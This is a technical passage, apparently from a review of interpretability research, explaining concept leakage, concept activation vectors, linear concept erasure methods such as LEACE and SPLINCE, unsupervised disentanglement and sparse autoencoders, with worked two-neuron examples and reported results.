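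His proposal is to keep the extra information away from the part that a user edits. Suppose each concept's representation consists of an editable part $\bar c_i$ and a remainder $R_i$, and let $R$ be all the remainders together. He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{sufficiency:}\quad I(y;R\mid c)\approx I(y;x\mid c)$$

$$\text{localisation:}\quad I(y;\bar c_i\mid R_i,\hat c_{-i})\approx I(y;c_i\mid c_{-i})$$

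where $-i$ means all the concepts except $i$. Sufficiency requires the remainder to contain everything about the label that the concept list omits. Localisation requires the editable part to contribute as much about the label as the true concept would. The code with 0.7 and 0.9 fails because the cause of the effusion is in the number that the radiologist changes. A model that stored the cause in a separate unit could pass.

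To encourage this, he adds a second task loss, computed after setting all the editable parts to their true values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f(y\mid c,R)\big]$$

With the best possible label predictor, this loss equals $H(y\mid c)-I(y;R\mid c)$. The first term depends only on the data, so minimising the loss maximises the second, which is the information that sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that the editable part is already separate from the remainder. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training will tend to produce this separation, because a network that receives a concept's true value does not have to learn to store it elsewhere.

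He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. A strict bottleneck, whose label predictor was trained on true concepts, identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 extra unconstrained units and the new loss identified 73.3%, and its concept predictions were almost as good (AUROC 93.7 versus 93.9). Correcting its predicted concepts also improved its accuracy, whereas doing so had little effect in the same design without the new loss.

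To see whether the two models used concepts the same way, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.3 of its five with the strict one. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, and the leaky model without the new loss shared only 2.0. But this comparison leaves out most of the 522 inputs, and hundreds of small weights on the unconstrained units could together matter more than the five largest. Replacing the concepts with random ones, as Zabounidis and colleagues did, would be a stronger test.

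Benign leakage also doesn't guarantee that corrections help. Suppose the label is simply the concept, the encoder's score is sometimes wrong, and the residual records when it is wrong. A label predictor that reverses the score whenever the residual indicates an error is always right. This arrangement meets both conditions exactly. But if a user corrects a wrong score, the predictor still reverses it and gets the label wrong. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove more generally that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the conditions describe only the representation, and that successful correction also depends on the label predictor. His additional loss would penalise the predictor in the example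 above.

That loss covers only the case where a user corrects every concept, but most users will correct only a few. Partial corrections can make a prediction worse when two errors cancel out. If the severity of arthritis depends on the number of signs, a model that misses one sign and wrongly detects another may still give the right grade, and correcting only one error makes the grade wrong. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty for any increase in the task loss as concepts are corrected one after another. They report that combining this penalty with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss substantially reduces the harm from partial corrections without making the model less accurate.

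### When the leaked part is a shortcut

Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage counts a shortcut the same as real evidence. He accepts that leaked information may include shortcuts, but sets the problem aside because, as he rightly says, every kind of neural network can learn them. Suppose the concept list for the chest X-ray data contains one sign that matches the effusion label in 80% of images, whatever the patient's sex. Knowing the sign leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about effusion. Sex matches the label in 95% of images, so a remainder that contained only the patient's sex would remove 0.49 of those bits, about two thirds of what sufficiency still requires.

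When an image is too blurred to settle the diagnosis, full sufficiency requires the remainder to include sex, because sex improves the prediction on the training data. The additional loss also pushes the network to include it. Such leakage is harmless for editing concepts but harmful under a correlation shift. A radiologist could correct the listed sign in every image, and the model would still misdiagnose patients at a hospital where the link between sex and effusion was reversed.

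An earlier experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues shows that a concept model can learn a shortcut that its concept accuracy doesn't reveal. They trained two identical bottleneck models on drawings whose concepts fully determined the label. For one model, they gave each training image a 75% chance of having a background colour specific to its class. On test images without these colours, both models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the model trained with the colours was much worse at predicting the label. It also had higher impurity scores, which suggests that its concept scores had encoded the background.

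This model had no residual, so a strict list of concepts does not keep shortcuts out unless something also limits what the scores contain. If the list is incomplete, a separate residual at least shows where the unnamed information is. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding one to their own model as future work, which brings their position close to Espinosa Zarlenga's. Developers could then label known nuisance signals such as sex and penalise their mutual information with the residual, conditional on the diagnosis. To look for unlabelled shortcuts, they could set all the concepts to their true values and compare accuracy across hospitals. A large drop at one hospital would suggest that the residual depends on something specific to the training data.

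## How can a concept's direction be separated from its correlate in a trained network?

The penalties and bottlenecks above shape a representation during training. Often the network is already trained, and researchers have to find a *concept direction* in it, a vector in activation space that they take to represent the concept. If the concept has a close correlate, the vector is likely to represent some of both. The mix depends on the method used to find the vector, as a layer of two neurons can show.

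### Reading a concept and changing it

Let the two activations be

$$a_1 = s + n, \qquad a_2 = n$$

where $s$ is the concept and $n$ is a nuisance signal, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives $s$ exactly, so the best linear probe for $s$ has the weights $(1,-1)$. These weights are the *decoder*. If $s$ and $n$ are uncorrelated, the second neuron contains nothing about $s$, yet it gets as large a weight as the first. The probe uses it only to cancel $n$.

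The *pattern* is the vector of each neuron's covariance with $s$, and it describes how the activations vary with the concept. If $s$ and $n$ are uncorrelated, the pattern is $(1,0)$. If their correlation is $r$, it becomes $(1+r,\,r)$, because the second neuron now tends to rise and fall with $s$. The decoder stays the same, since $a_1-a_2=s$ for any $r$.

Researchers use a direction $v$ to read a concept, by taking the weighted sum $v\cdot a$ of the activations $a$, and to change it, by adding $v$ to the activations. Adding $v$ has the same effect as raising $s$ by $v_1-v_2$ and $n$ by $v_2$. The table shows what each direction does.

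| Direction | What it reads | Change in $s$ when added | Change in $n$ when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, $(1,-1)$ | $s$ | 2 | −1 |
| Pattern at $r=0$, $(1,0)$ | $s+n$ | 1 | 0 |
| Pattern at $r=0.8$, $(1.8,0.8)$ | $1.8s+2.6n$ | 1 | 0.8 |

The decoder is perfect for reading the concept but poor for editing it, because adding the decoder to the activations also lowers the nuisance signal. The pattern is perfect for editing but poor for reading when the concept and the nuisance signal are uncorrelated, and at a correlation of 0.8 it is good for neither.

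The decoder is unaffected by the correlation only because these activations contain no noise. If we add independent noise with a variance of 0.1 to each neuron, the best decoder at $r=0.8$ is about $(0.65,-0.34)$, and its output is $0.65s+0.31n$ plus noise. The decoder now uses the nuisance signal as evidence about the concept, just as a classifier uses the patient's sex when an X-ray is blurred.

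Haufe and colleagues distinguished the decoder from the pattern in 2014, for linear models of brain-imaging data. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues cite that work in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) when they warn that a direction chosen to separate two classes also picks up noise and unrelated features.

### Concept activation vectors

The best-known kind of concept direction is the *concept activation vector* (CAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. Researchers collect images with and without the concept, then train a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations on the two sets. The CAV is the classifier's weight vector, so it is a decoder.

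A common use is *testing with CAVs* (TCAV), which takes a tiny step along the CAV for each image of a class and checks whether the network's score for that class rises. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it does. Suppose the output of the two-neuron layer is $a_2$, so the network uses $n$ and ignores $s$. A step along the decoder $(1,-1)$ lowers the output for every image, so the TCAV score is 0%, which wrongly suggests that $s$ always counts against the class. A step along the pattern $(1.8,0.8)$ raises the output for every image, so the score is 100%, which wrongly suggests that $s$ always counts in favor of the class.

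Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call a concept activation vector (CAV) *entangled* with another concept if images containing that other concept always score higher along the CAV than images without it. A TCAV score for one concept then includes the effect of the other, although it is labeled with only the first. When they examined a published use of CAVs for diagnosing melanoma, they found that entangled concepts made the explanations uninterpretable. They also found that the choice of comparison images could substantially change a CAV's meaning.

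In the X-ray data, 95% of patients with an effusion are men, compared with 5% of those without. If the effects of disease and sex on the activations add up, the difference between the two groups' mean activations is the effect of an effusion plus 0.9 times the effect of being male. Comparing men with and without an effusion would cancel the effect of sex, but only one man in twenty has no effusion.

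Pahde and colleagues proposed *pattern-CAVs*, which reverse the regression. Instead of predicting the concept from the activations, they predict the activations from the concept:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \big\|Z - t\,w^\top - \mathbf{1}b^\top\big\|^2$$

where each row of $Z$ holds the activations for one image and $t$ lists the labels, coded as +1 or −1. The solution $w$ is half the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. Neurons that merely help to cancel noise therefore get no weight, and the result resists noise better than a classifier's weights do. But it still includes whatever accompanies the concept in the data, like the pattern $(1.8,0.8)$.

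### Making the directions perpendicular

Erogullari and colleagues started from pattern-CAVs for the 40 labels in CelebA, an archive of celebrity photographs. Beards and neckties often occur together there, since both appear mostly in pictures of men, and their CAVs point in similar directions. The paper's remedy is to train all the CAVs together with a penalty on similar directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\big\|CC^\top - I\big\|_F^2$$

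Each row of $C$ is one CAV. If the rows have unit length, $CC^\top$ contains the cosines between them, and the penalty is zero when every pair is perpendicular. The first term keeps each CAV close to its own pattern, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Erogullari and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, using CelebA and computer-drawn birds in which they made beak type correlate with tail type. After 300 rounds of training, the CAVs were nearly or completely perpendicular. To check that each CAV still represented its own concept, they used AUROC to measure how well it separated images with the concept from images without it. The AUROC fell slightly on average, but it rose for some labels, most for "pale skin", and fell for others, most for "young". With a very large $\alpha$, the directions stayed perpendicular but no longer represented their concepts.

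Small values of $\alpha$ even raised the average AUROC, which the paper attributes to training the CAVs jointly. The two-neuron example suggests another reason. A pattern detects its concept poorly, and moving it away from the pattern for $n$ makes it more like a decoder. But AUROC is a weak check here, because the photographs contain the same correlations that mixed the concepts' directions, so a "necktie" vector that also responds to beards can score well. Images in which beards and neckties are uncorrelated would give a better test.

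The editing experiments are more direct. One added the "necktie" vector to the internal code of a diffusion autoencoder, a model that encodes a photograph and can generate a new one from the altered code. In some pictures, the original vector added a moustache and glasses along with the tie. The perpendicular vector added the tie with much less change to the face. The paper shows this with example pictures rather than measurements.

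The other experiment removed a shortcut from a classifier for blond hair. In the training data, 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others had a printed timestamp. A white box appeared in half of the pictures with a timestamp and in a tenth of those without. The classifier learned to rely on the timestamp, and did badly when every test picture had one. Subtracting activations along the original timestamp vector helped slightly, but greatly reduced accuracy on clean pictures. With the perpendicular vector, the classifier did well on both sets. The conditions were favourable, though, since the timestamp and the box were separate objects that the experimenters had inserted.

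### Should correlated concepts have perpendicular directions?

The correlation between two variables in the data does not determine the angle between their directions in the network. In the two-neuron layer, raising $s$ by one changes the activations by $(1,0)$, and raising $n$ by one changes them by $(1,1)$. These directions are 45° apart even if $s$ and $n$ are independent, so a method that requires the directions to be orthogonal cannot recover both.

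Making the directions perpendicular may still improve on the patterns. At $r=0.8$, the patterns for $s$ and $n$ are $(1.8,0.8)$ and $(1.8,1)$, only 5° apart. The closest pair of perpendicular unit vectors is about $(0.94,-0.34)$ and $(0.34,0.94)$. Using the first to increase $s$ by one lowers $n$ by 0.26, whereas the pattern for $s$ raises it by 0.8, so the correction overshoots but leaves a smaller error. The improvement is smaller for the second vector, which lowers $s$ by 0.64 when used to increase $n$ by one, compared with a rise of 0.8 for the pattern.

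The angle also depends on how each neuron's activation is scaled. If we double the first neuron's output and halve the weights applied to it in later layers, the network's output stays the same, but the angle between the two directions shrinks from 45° to 27°.

Some concepts are also related by meaning. CelebA has labels for "goatee" and "no beard", and for black, brown and blond hair. A person with a goatee can't also be beardless, so perpendicular vectors for those two labels would misrepresent them. The paper's method lets users strengthen or relax the penalty for chosen pairs, but users then have to decide which correlations follow from the concepts' meanings and which are only coincidences in the dataset.

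A more useful condition is that the decoder for one concept should be perpendicular to the change that the other concept produces. The decoder $(1,-1)$ meets this condition because its dot product with $(1,1)$ is zero, so a change in $n$ does not alter the reading of $s$. We can estimate these changes by predicting each neuron from $s$ and $n$ together rather than from $s$ alone. This gives $(1,0)$ for $s$ and $(1,1)$ for $n$ unless the two signals are perfectly correlated. It requires labels for the nuisance signal and enough examples in which the two signals disagree.

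### Erasing a concept with repeated probes

Researchers may want to remove a concept and keep everything else, rather than find a clean direction for it. Below, $s$ is the signal to erase, such as a patient's sex, and $n$ is the signal to keep, such as an effusion.

Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT by repeatedly probing and projecting. This method is called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), and Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in 2020.

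In the two-neuron layer, the first probe is $(1,-1)$. Removing that direction replaces both activations with their average:

$$a_1' = a_2' = \tfrac12 s + n$$

The second neuron did not depend on $s$ before, and now it does. A new probe can still predict $s$, so the method also removes the one remaining direction, which leaves nothing of either signal. This happens at both $r=0$ and $r=0.8$.

INLP fails here because it treats the decoder as the place where the concept is stored. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) cites a proof by Kumar et al. (2022) that INLP can needlessly damage useful parts of a representation that are perpendicular to the concept. INLP also guarantees only that the last probe fails. When Belrose et al. used it to erase parts of speech from BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a probe could still beat the best constant guess.

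### Erasing it in one step

Belrose and colleagues derive a method that removes only as many dimensions as necessary. They start from the fact that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the mean activations are the same for every value of the concept. They call this *linear guardedness*. For a yes-or-no concept, this means the pattern is zero.

One half of the proof starts from the assumption that all the groups have the same mean activations. A linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on that mean, so every group gets the same average score. The usual losses are convex, so the average loss over a group is at least the loss at its average score. The classifier therefore does no better than one that gives every input that score.

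Many projections make the means equal. *Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. It first transforms the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and finally reverses the transformation. For a single yes-or-no concept, these steps amount to

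$$a' = a - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}\,\hat s$$

where $\hat s$ is the best linear prediction of $s$ from the activations, measured from its mean. LEACE thus uses the decoder to estimate how much of the concept an input contains, and the pattern to decide where to subtract it. For the part-of-speech labels in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions.

In the two-neuron layer, $\hat s$ equals $s$, so LEACE subtracts $(1+r,\,r)\,s$:

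$$a_1' = a_2' = n - rs$$

If $r=0$, the remaining signal is $n$, which we wanted to keep. Otherwise, LEACE has removed the part of $n$ that can be predicted from $s$, leaving only $1-r^2$ of the variance of $n$, or 36% at $r=0.8$. Any linear method that removes the correlation with $s$ from these two neurons leaves either a multiple of $n-rs$ or nothing, so a different projection would not avoid the loss.

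The guarantee also holds only for the correlation in the fitting data. Suppose we fit LEACE at $r=0.8$ and apply it at another hospital, where $s$ and $n$ are uncorrelated. The remainder $n-0.8s$ then has a correlation of −0.62 with $s$, so a new linear probe could detect the concept we had erased.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then measured how well a classifier could still identify professions. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the classifier recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. A linear classifier still could not detect gender across all the biographies together, so the retrained classifier must have used differences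 that remained within professions.

### Protecting the task

Erasure can remove part of the signal we want to keep, so several methods also use labels for the task. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) look for two small sets of directions at once, one for the task and one for the spurious concept. They require the two sets to be perpendicular and remove only the spurious one. They report better results than earlier removal methods on images of birds against backgrounds, on CelebA and on pairs of sentences. The two-neuron layer would violate the requirement, because the decoders for $s$ and $n$ are not perpendicular, and neither are the directions of change for $s$ and $n$.

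A later paper, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, points out that this approach gives up linear guardedness. Their own method, SPLINCE, keeps it and adds a constraint. If $y$ is the task label and $P$ the projection, they require

$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,s)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,y)=\mathrm{Cov}(a,y)$$

and choose the projection that changes the activations least while meeting both conditions. The concept becomes linearly unreadable, and the covariance of each neuron with the task label stays exactly as it was. This is possible unless the concept and the task have patterns along the same direction.

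In the two-neuron layer at $r=0.8$, with $n$ as the task, the result is

$$a_1' = 5\,(n-0.8s), \qquad a_2' = 2.78\,(n-0.8s)$$

SPLINCE amplifies the same remainder that LEACE leaves until the covariances with $n$ are back to 1.8 and 1, without recovering any of the lost signal. The variance of the second neuron rises from 1 to 2.78.

Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that a new linear classifier trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after any two projections that remove the same directions. The classifier rescales its weights to compensate. The choice of projection matters if training penalises large weights or if the later layers are not retrained.

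They tested the first case by erasing gender while identifying professors, and by erasing a text's language while detecting abusive comments. When the correlation was strong in training, SPLINCE did better than LEACE on test data without it, both on average and for the worst-affected group.

For the second case, they edited the last layer of language models continuing sentences about a profession, such as "the plumber wanted that". One score measured how strongly stereotypes link the profession to men, and another measured how strongly the word itself indicates a man, as "waiter" does compared with "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6 before editing, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE, so both methods slightly reversed the stereotype. The corresponding factor for the factual score was 15.7 before editing, 12.1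 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE therefore strengthened the factual link rather than just preserving it, as the amplification in the example would suggest. In Llama 3 8B, the factual factor fell from 19.0 to 13.4 after SPLINCE and to 7.7 after LEACE.

SPLINCE produces the same exaggeration when it erases smiles from the pixels of photographs while preserving glasses. It tends to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without. According to the SPLINCE paper, the method can distort representations and sometimes fails in middle layers, and no theory yet predicts when it will outperform LEACE.

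### What an erased representation still contains

Two groups can have the same mean activation and still differ. In the earlier example, women have an activation of 0 and men have 1 or −1, so the means are equal and LEACE would change nothing. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LEACE on 85 pairs of CelebA labels, using representations from four image networks. After LEACE, linear probes for the erased label reached an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

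An eraser that works against all nonlinear probes would have to remove the concept in every form it could take. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers built for one family of nonlinear probes tend not to work against another. They suspect that hiding a concept from all nonlinear probes without destroying other information is intractable unless we know how the data were generated.

There is a further limit even for linear probes. Suppose someone knows the task label, as a doctor knows the diagnosis. In the two-neuron layer after LEACE, that person can subtract $n$ from $n-0.8s$ and recover $s$ exactly. He and colleagues prove that something like this is unavoidable when the task and the erased concept are correlated. Let $q$ be the share of images with the task label, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ the shares that show the concept among images with and without that label. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$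 be the mean activations of those two groups, and $c_1$ and $c_0$ the covariances of the activations with the concept inside each group. After LEACE, the total covariance is zero:

$$0 = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

If the task and the concept are correlated, $\rho_1$ differs from $\rho_0$, and if a linear probe can still detect the task, $\mu_1$ differs from $\mu_0$. When both hold, the last term is nonzero, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ cannot both be zero, and the concept remains linearly readable within at least one group. This also applies to SPLINCE, because it keeps the task's covariance by design.

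The proof and the solution both parallel the conflict between penalties on plain and conditional mutual information. He and colleagues propose *task-conditional LEACE*, which makes the concept's covariance zero within each task group and keeps the part that comes from the link between the labels. In the two-neuron layer, only the first neuron varies with $s$ when $n$ is held fixed, so the method removes the direction $(1,0)$ and leaves the second neuron, which contains $n$, unchanged.

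They tested it on chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, versus 11% of those without. The table gives AUROC on new patients. The probes for the tube also received the true diagnosis, and their scores compare only patients with the same diagnosis.

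| What the probe predicts | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, better of linear probe and neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE mainly reduced the performance of the linear probe for the disease. Before erasure, the probe detected treated collapsed lungs more easily than untreated ones, which suggests that it used the tube as a shortcut. After LEACE, it detected the treated ones much less easily, as we would expect if the erased concept has a negative weight in what remains. The neural network's performance fell only a little, so most of the evidence of disease remained in nonlinear form. The task-conditional method avoided about three quarters of the linear probe's loss and made the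 tube about as hard to detect as LEACE did.

These results come from one pair of labels, and each run had only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung for fitting the eraser. On CelebA, where most of the pairs were weakly correlated, the benefit appeared only in the more strongly correlated third of pairs. The planned test over all pairs was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

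He and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, which takes the average difference between the representations of images with and without a tube and subtracts it from that of every image with a tube. This made tubes easier to detect, raising the AUROC of a neural network given the diagnosis by 0.07 to 0.14 over the original representations. The average difference includes much of the effect of a collapsed lung, so subtracting it shifts the treated patients away from others with the same diagnosis.

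### Removing a background that is already known

The problem is easier with the pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, because the experimenters pasted in the backgrounds and know exactly which pixels belong to the bird. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) used this knowledge to try to remove the background from the representations of three pretrained image networks.

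They first looked for individual neurons to delete. For each neuron, they estimated how strongly it depended on the bird's pixels and on the background's. They then kept the neurons that depended most on the bird and trained a linear classifier on them. This helped with two of the networks but made the classifier worse with the third, DINOv2, probably because its neurons mix information from the bird and the background.

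They then trained a linear autoencoder, which multiplies the representation by a matrix to get three parts and rebuilds the representation from them. One part had to predict the bird and another the background, while the third held whatever else the reconstruction needed. A penalty based on HSIC discouraged dependence between the bird and background parts. They applied this penalty to rebalanced training data, so the two parts could be accurate without being dependent.

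The table shows the results for a network called ResNet-50. Accuracy is for the worst combination of bird and background.

| Features given to the linear classifier | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 neurons | 60.2 |
| 20 directions with the most variance | 51.3 |
| 100 neurons that depend most on the bird | 67.7 |
| Bird part of the autoencoder | 78.7 |
| 20 directions with the most variance in the bird part | 81.7 |
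| All neurons, classifier trained on balanced backgrounds | 82.9 |

Deleting neurons closed only about a third of the gap between ordinary training and training on balanced backgrounds, even with a mask for every bird. The autoencoder closed most of it, so a linear transformation can undo much of the mixing in this network. The bird part must still have kept some of the background, since narrowing it to 20 directions improved the result further. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that training the bird part shrinks the directions that carry the background, which would explain why keeping the directions with the most variance helps in the bird part but hurts in the original representation.

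The best result only matches what balanced data achieved directly, since the difference of about one point is well within the variation between runs. The autoencoder also requires a background label for every training image, so it could not have removed an unlabelled spurious feature.

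## Can features be separated without labels?

Most of the methods above need labels for the nuisance signal as well as the concept. A hospital may know each patient's sex but not which scanner or image filter was used for each X-ray, so a network that could separate the signals without labels would be useful. Many methods train a network to describe unlabelled data using features that are independent of one another. But independence alone isn't enough to identify the right features, and requiring it rules them out when the real signals are correlated.

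### Why independence is not enough

Suppose two properties of an image, $c_1$ and $c_2$, are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. An encoder could output them as they are, or it could output

$$z_1 = \frac{c_1+c_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{c_2-c_1}{\sqrt2}$$

This rotates the pair by 45°, so each new feature depends equally on both properties. The covariance of the new features is half the difference between the variances of $c_2$ and $c_1$, which is zero because those variances are equal. The new features are jointly normal, so their mutual information is also zero, as it is for the originals. A decoder can undo the rotation, so both pairs reconstruct the images equally well. The same holds for any other angle, and more data would not help distinguish the pairs.

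Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem is general. For any set of independent continuous features, we can build a mixed set in three steps:

1. Replace each feature's value with the value at the same percentile of a normal distribution.
2. Rotate the resulting vector.
3. Reverse the first step.

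The new features have the same distribution as the original ones, but each depends on all of the originals. Unsupervised learning therefore cannot find the right features without a further assumption about the data or the network.

### When the real properties are correlated

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) study what happens when the properties themselves are dependent. They use *variational autoencoders* (VAEs), which compress each image into a short code and then use a decoder to rebuild the image from it. Training also pulls the codes towards a fixed distribution, usually independent standard normals, so that the decoder can generate new images from random codes.

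Their example is a set of pictures of people, in which foot length $f$ and body height $h$ are correlated. Suppose both are standardised and jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.8. If the code had one entry for each, the decoder would combine every foot length with every height and generate too many short people with large feet. The following code fits the data exactly:

$$z_1 = \frac{h+f}{1.90}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{f-h}{0.63}$$

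These entries are independent standard normals, but $z_1$ measures overall size and $z_2$ measures foot length relative to height.

Träuble and colleagues prove that if the real properties are dependent and the model assumes independent code entries, a model that matches the data exactly cannot have one entry per property. The correct code, which does have one entry per property, is among those that fit best when the properties are independent, but it fits worse than a code that mixes them when they are correlated. With a perfect decoder, the shortfall equals the mutual information between the properties, which is 0.51 nats per image in this example.

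They tested this by training 2,880 VAEs of six types on images of simple objects, with one pair of properties correlated in most of the datasets. They then scored each pair of properties, with higher scores meaning the two were harder to assign to separate code entries. For object size and viewing angle, the score rose from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.38 with the strongest, while the median for other pairs stayed near 0.09. In two other datasets, the score rose much less, from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. Standard scores that average over all properties did not show the problem.

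### A few labels, or pairs of images

The mixed codes still contained both properties. One model could rebuild images with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in its training data. Träuble and colleagues could therefore separate the properties with few labels. They fitted a linear regression from the two mixed entries to the two properties and replaced the entries with its predictions. With 100 labelled images, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000, it fell only slightly further, to 0.15. This method can fail if the properties are mixed across more than two entries, or if a property such as colour has no natural order.

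Another remedy trains on pairs of images that differ in one property, with no label identifying that property. If only foot length changes, both entries of the mixed code above change, but only one entry of a separated code does. The training method estimates which entries the two images share and makes them equal, which favours the separated code. The resulting models were much less entangled and often reached a perfect score on a standard measure, even though the pairs preserved the correlation in the data.

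X-rays of the same patient before and after treatment for an effusion would be natural pairs of this kind, since the patient's sex stays the same. Pairs that differ only in sex are not available, and Träuble and colleagues make the same point about sensitive attributes in general.

### Assumptions that make the features unique

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general way to check whether a set of assumptions is enough to recover concepts without labels. Concepts are treated as hidden variables that generate a network's activations. A researcher states which distributions the concepts may have and how they may be mixed into activations. The concepts are *identifiable* if every permitted explanation of the activations gives the same concepts, apart from harmless changes such as their order or scale.

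Their main theorem is about transformations of the concepts that keep the concepts' distribution within the permitted class and can be cancelled by switching to another permitted mixing. If all such transformations are harmless, the concepts are identifiable. The theorem requires that the mixing lose no information about the concepts, though it allows certain kinds of noise.

If the concepts are independent Gaussians with equal variance and the mixing is linear, rotating them gives features that are also independent and fit the data equally well, so the concepts are not identifiable. Suppose instead that $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Their values fill a square, and a 45° rotation turns it into a diamond. When the rotated feature $z_1$ has its largest value, 1.41, the other feature, $z_2$, must be zero, so the two are dependent. Their covariance is still zero,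 but their mutual information is $1-\ln2=0.31$ nats. In his 1994 work on *independent component analysis*, Comon proved that independence identifies the concepts if the mixing is linear and at most one concept is Gaussian.

This result still requires independent concepts, so it does not apply to sex and effusion in the X-ray data. An alternative is to assume sparsity, meaning that each input contains at most $s$ active concepts. Suppose the activations are $Gc$, where $c$ contains the concept values and each column of the matrix $G$ is the direction for one concept. There may be more concepts than neurons. Squires and Ravikumar recover the classical result that the concepts are identifiable, up to order and scale, if every set of $2s$ columns is linearly independent. Without this condition, two different combinations of at most $s$ concepts could produce the same activations.

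The two-neuron layer from the previous section, where one concept has the direction $(1,0)$ and the other $(1,1)$, shows why sparsity helps. If only one concept is active at a time, the activations lie on two lines, one along each concept's direction. The concepts don't have to be independent, and their directions don't have to be perpendicular. But every combination of $s$ concepts must occur at least occasionally, so the guarantee fails if one concept never appears without another.

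### How sparse autoencoders work

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) applies this idea to a trained network. It rewrites each activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $f$ is a *latent*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. The usual loss is

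$$\mathcal{L} = \|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j$$

where the first term measures reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero. An alternative, TopK, simply keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a latent and try to name what they have in common.

Ordinary SAEs assume that the concepts are sparse and mixed linearly, but they don't enforce the condition on sets of $2s$ columns, so Squires and Ravikumar's guarantee doesn't cover them. The guarantee also requires unlimited data and sparse concepts.

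### Sparse features can be redundant

Sparsity limits how many latents are active for one input, but redundancy depends on how latents vary together across inputs. For example, splitting one SAE latent into two completely redundant copies, each with the same direction and half the activation, changes neither the reconstruction nor the L1 penalty.

A sparsity penalty can even favour dependent features. Suppose half of a set of pictures are red, half show triangles, and the two properties are independent. With one latent for "red" and one for "triangle", an average of one latent is active per picture. With separate latents for "red only", "triangle only" and "red triangle", the average falls to 0.75. If the two original directions are perpendicular and of unit length, the average L1 penalty also falls, from 1 to 0.85. Yet "red only" and "triangle only" share 0.12 bits of information because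 they are never active together, whereas "red" and "triangle" share none.

#### Absorption

*Feature absorption* has a similar cause. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to represent cities in the USA but does not activate on New York or Detroit. Each of those cities has its own latent, which also contains the direction for "US city", so one active latent can represent both features.

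The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Suppose "US city" and "New York" have perpendicular directions of unit length. Representing New York with both latents gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activations with a penalty of 1.41. Anyone who uses the general latent to detect US cities will then miss New York. Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which the specific feature occurs only when the general one does, and it gets worse as the dictionary grows.

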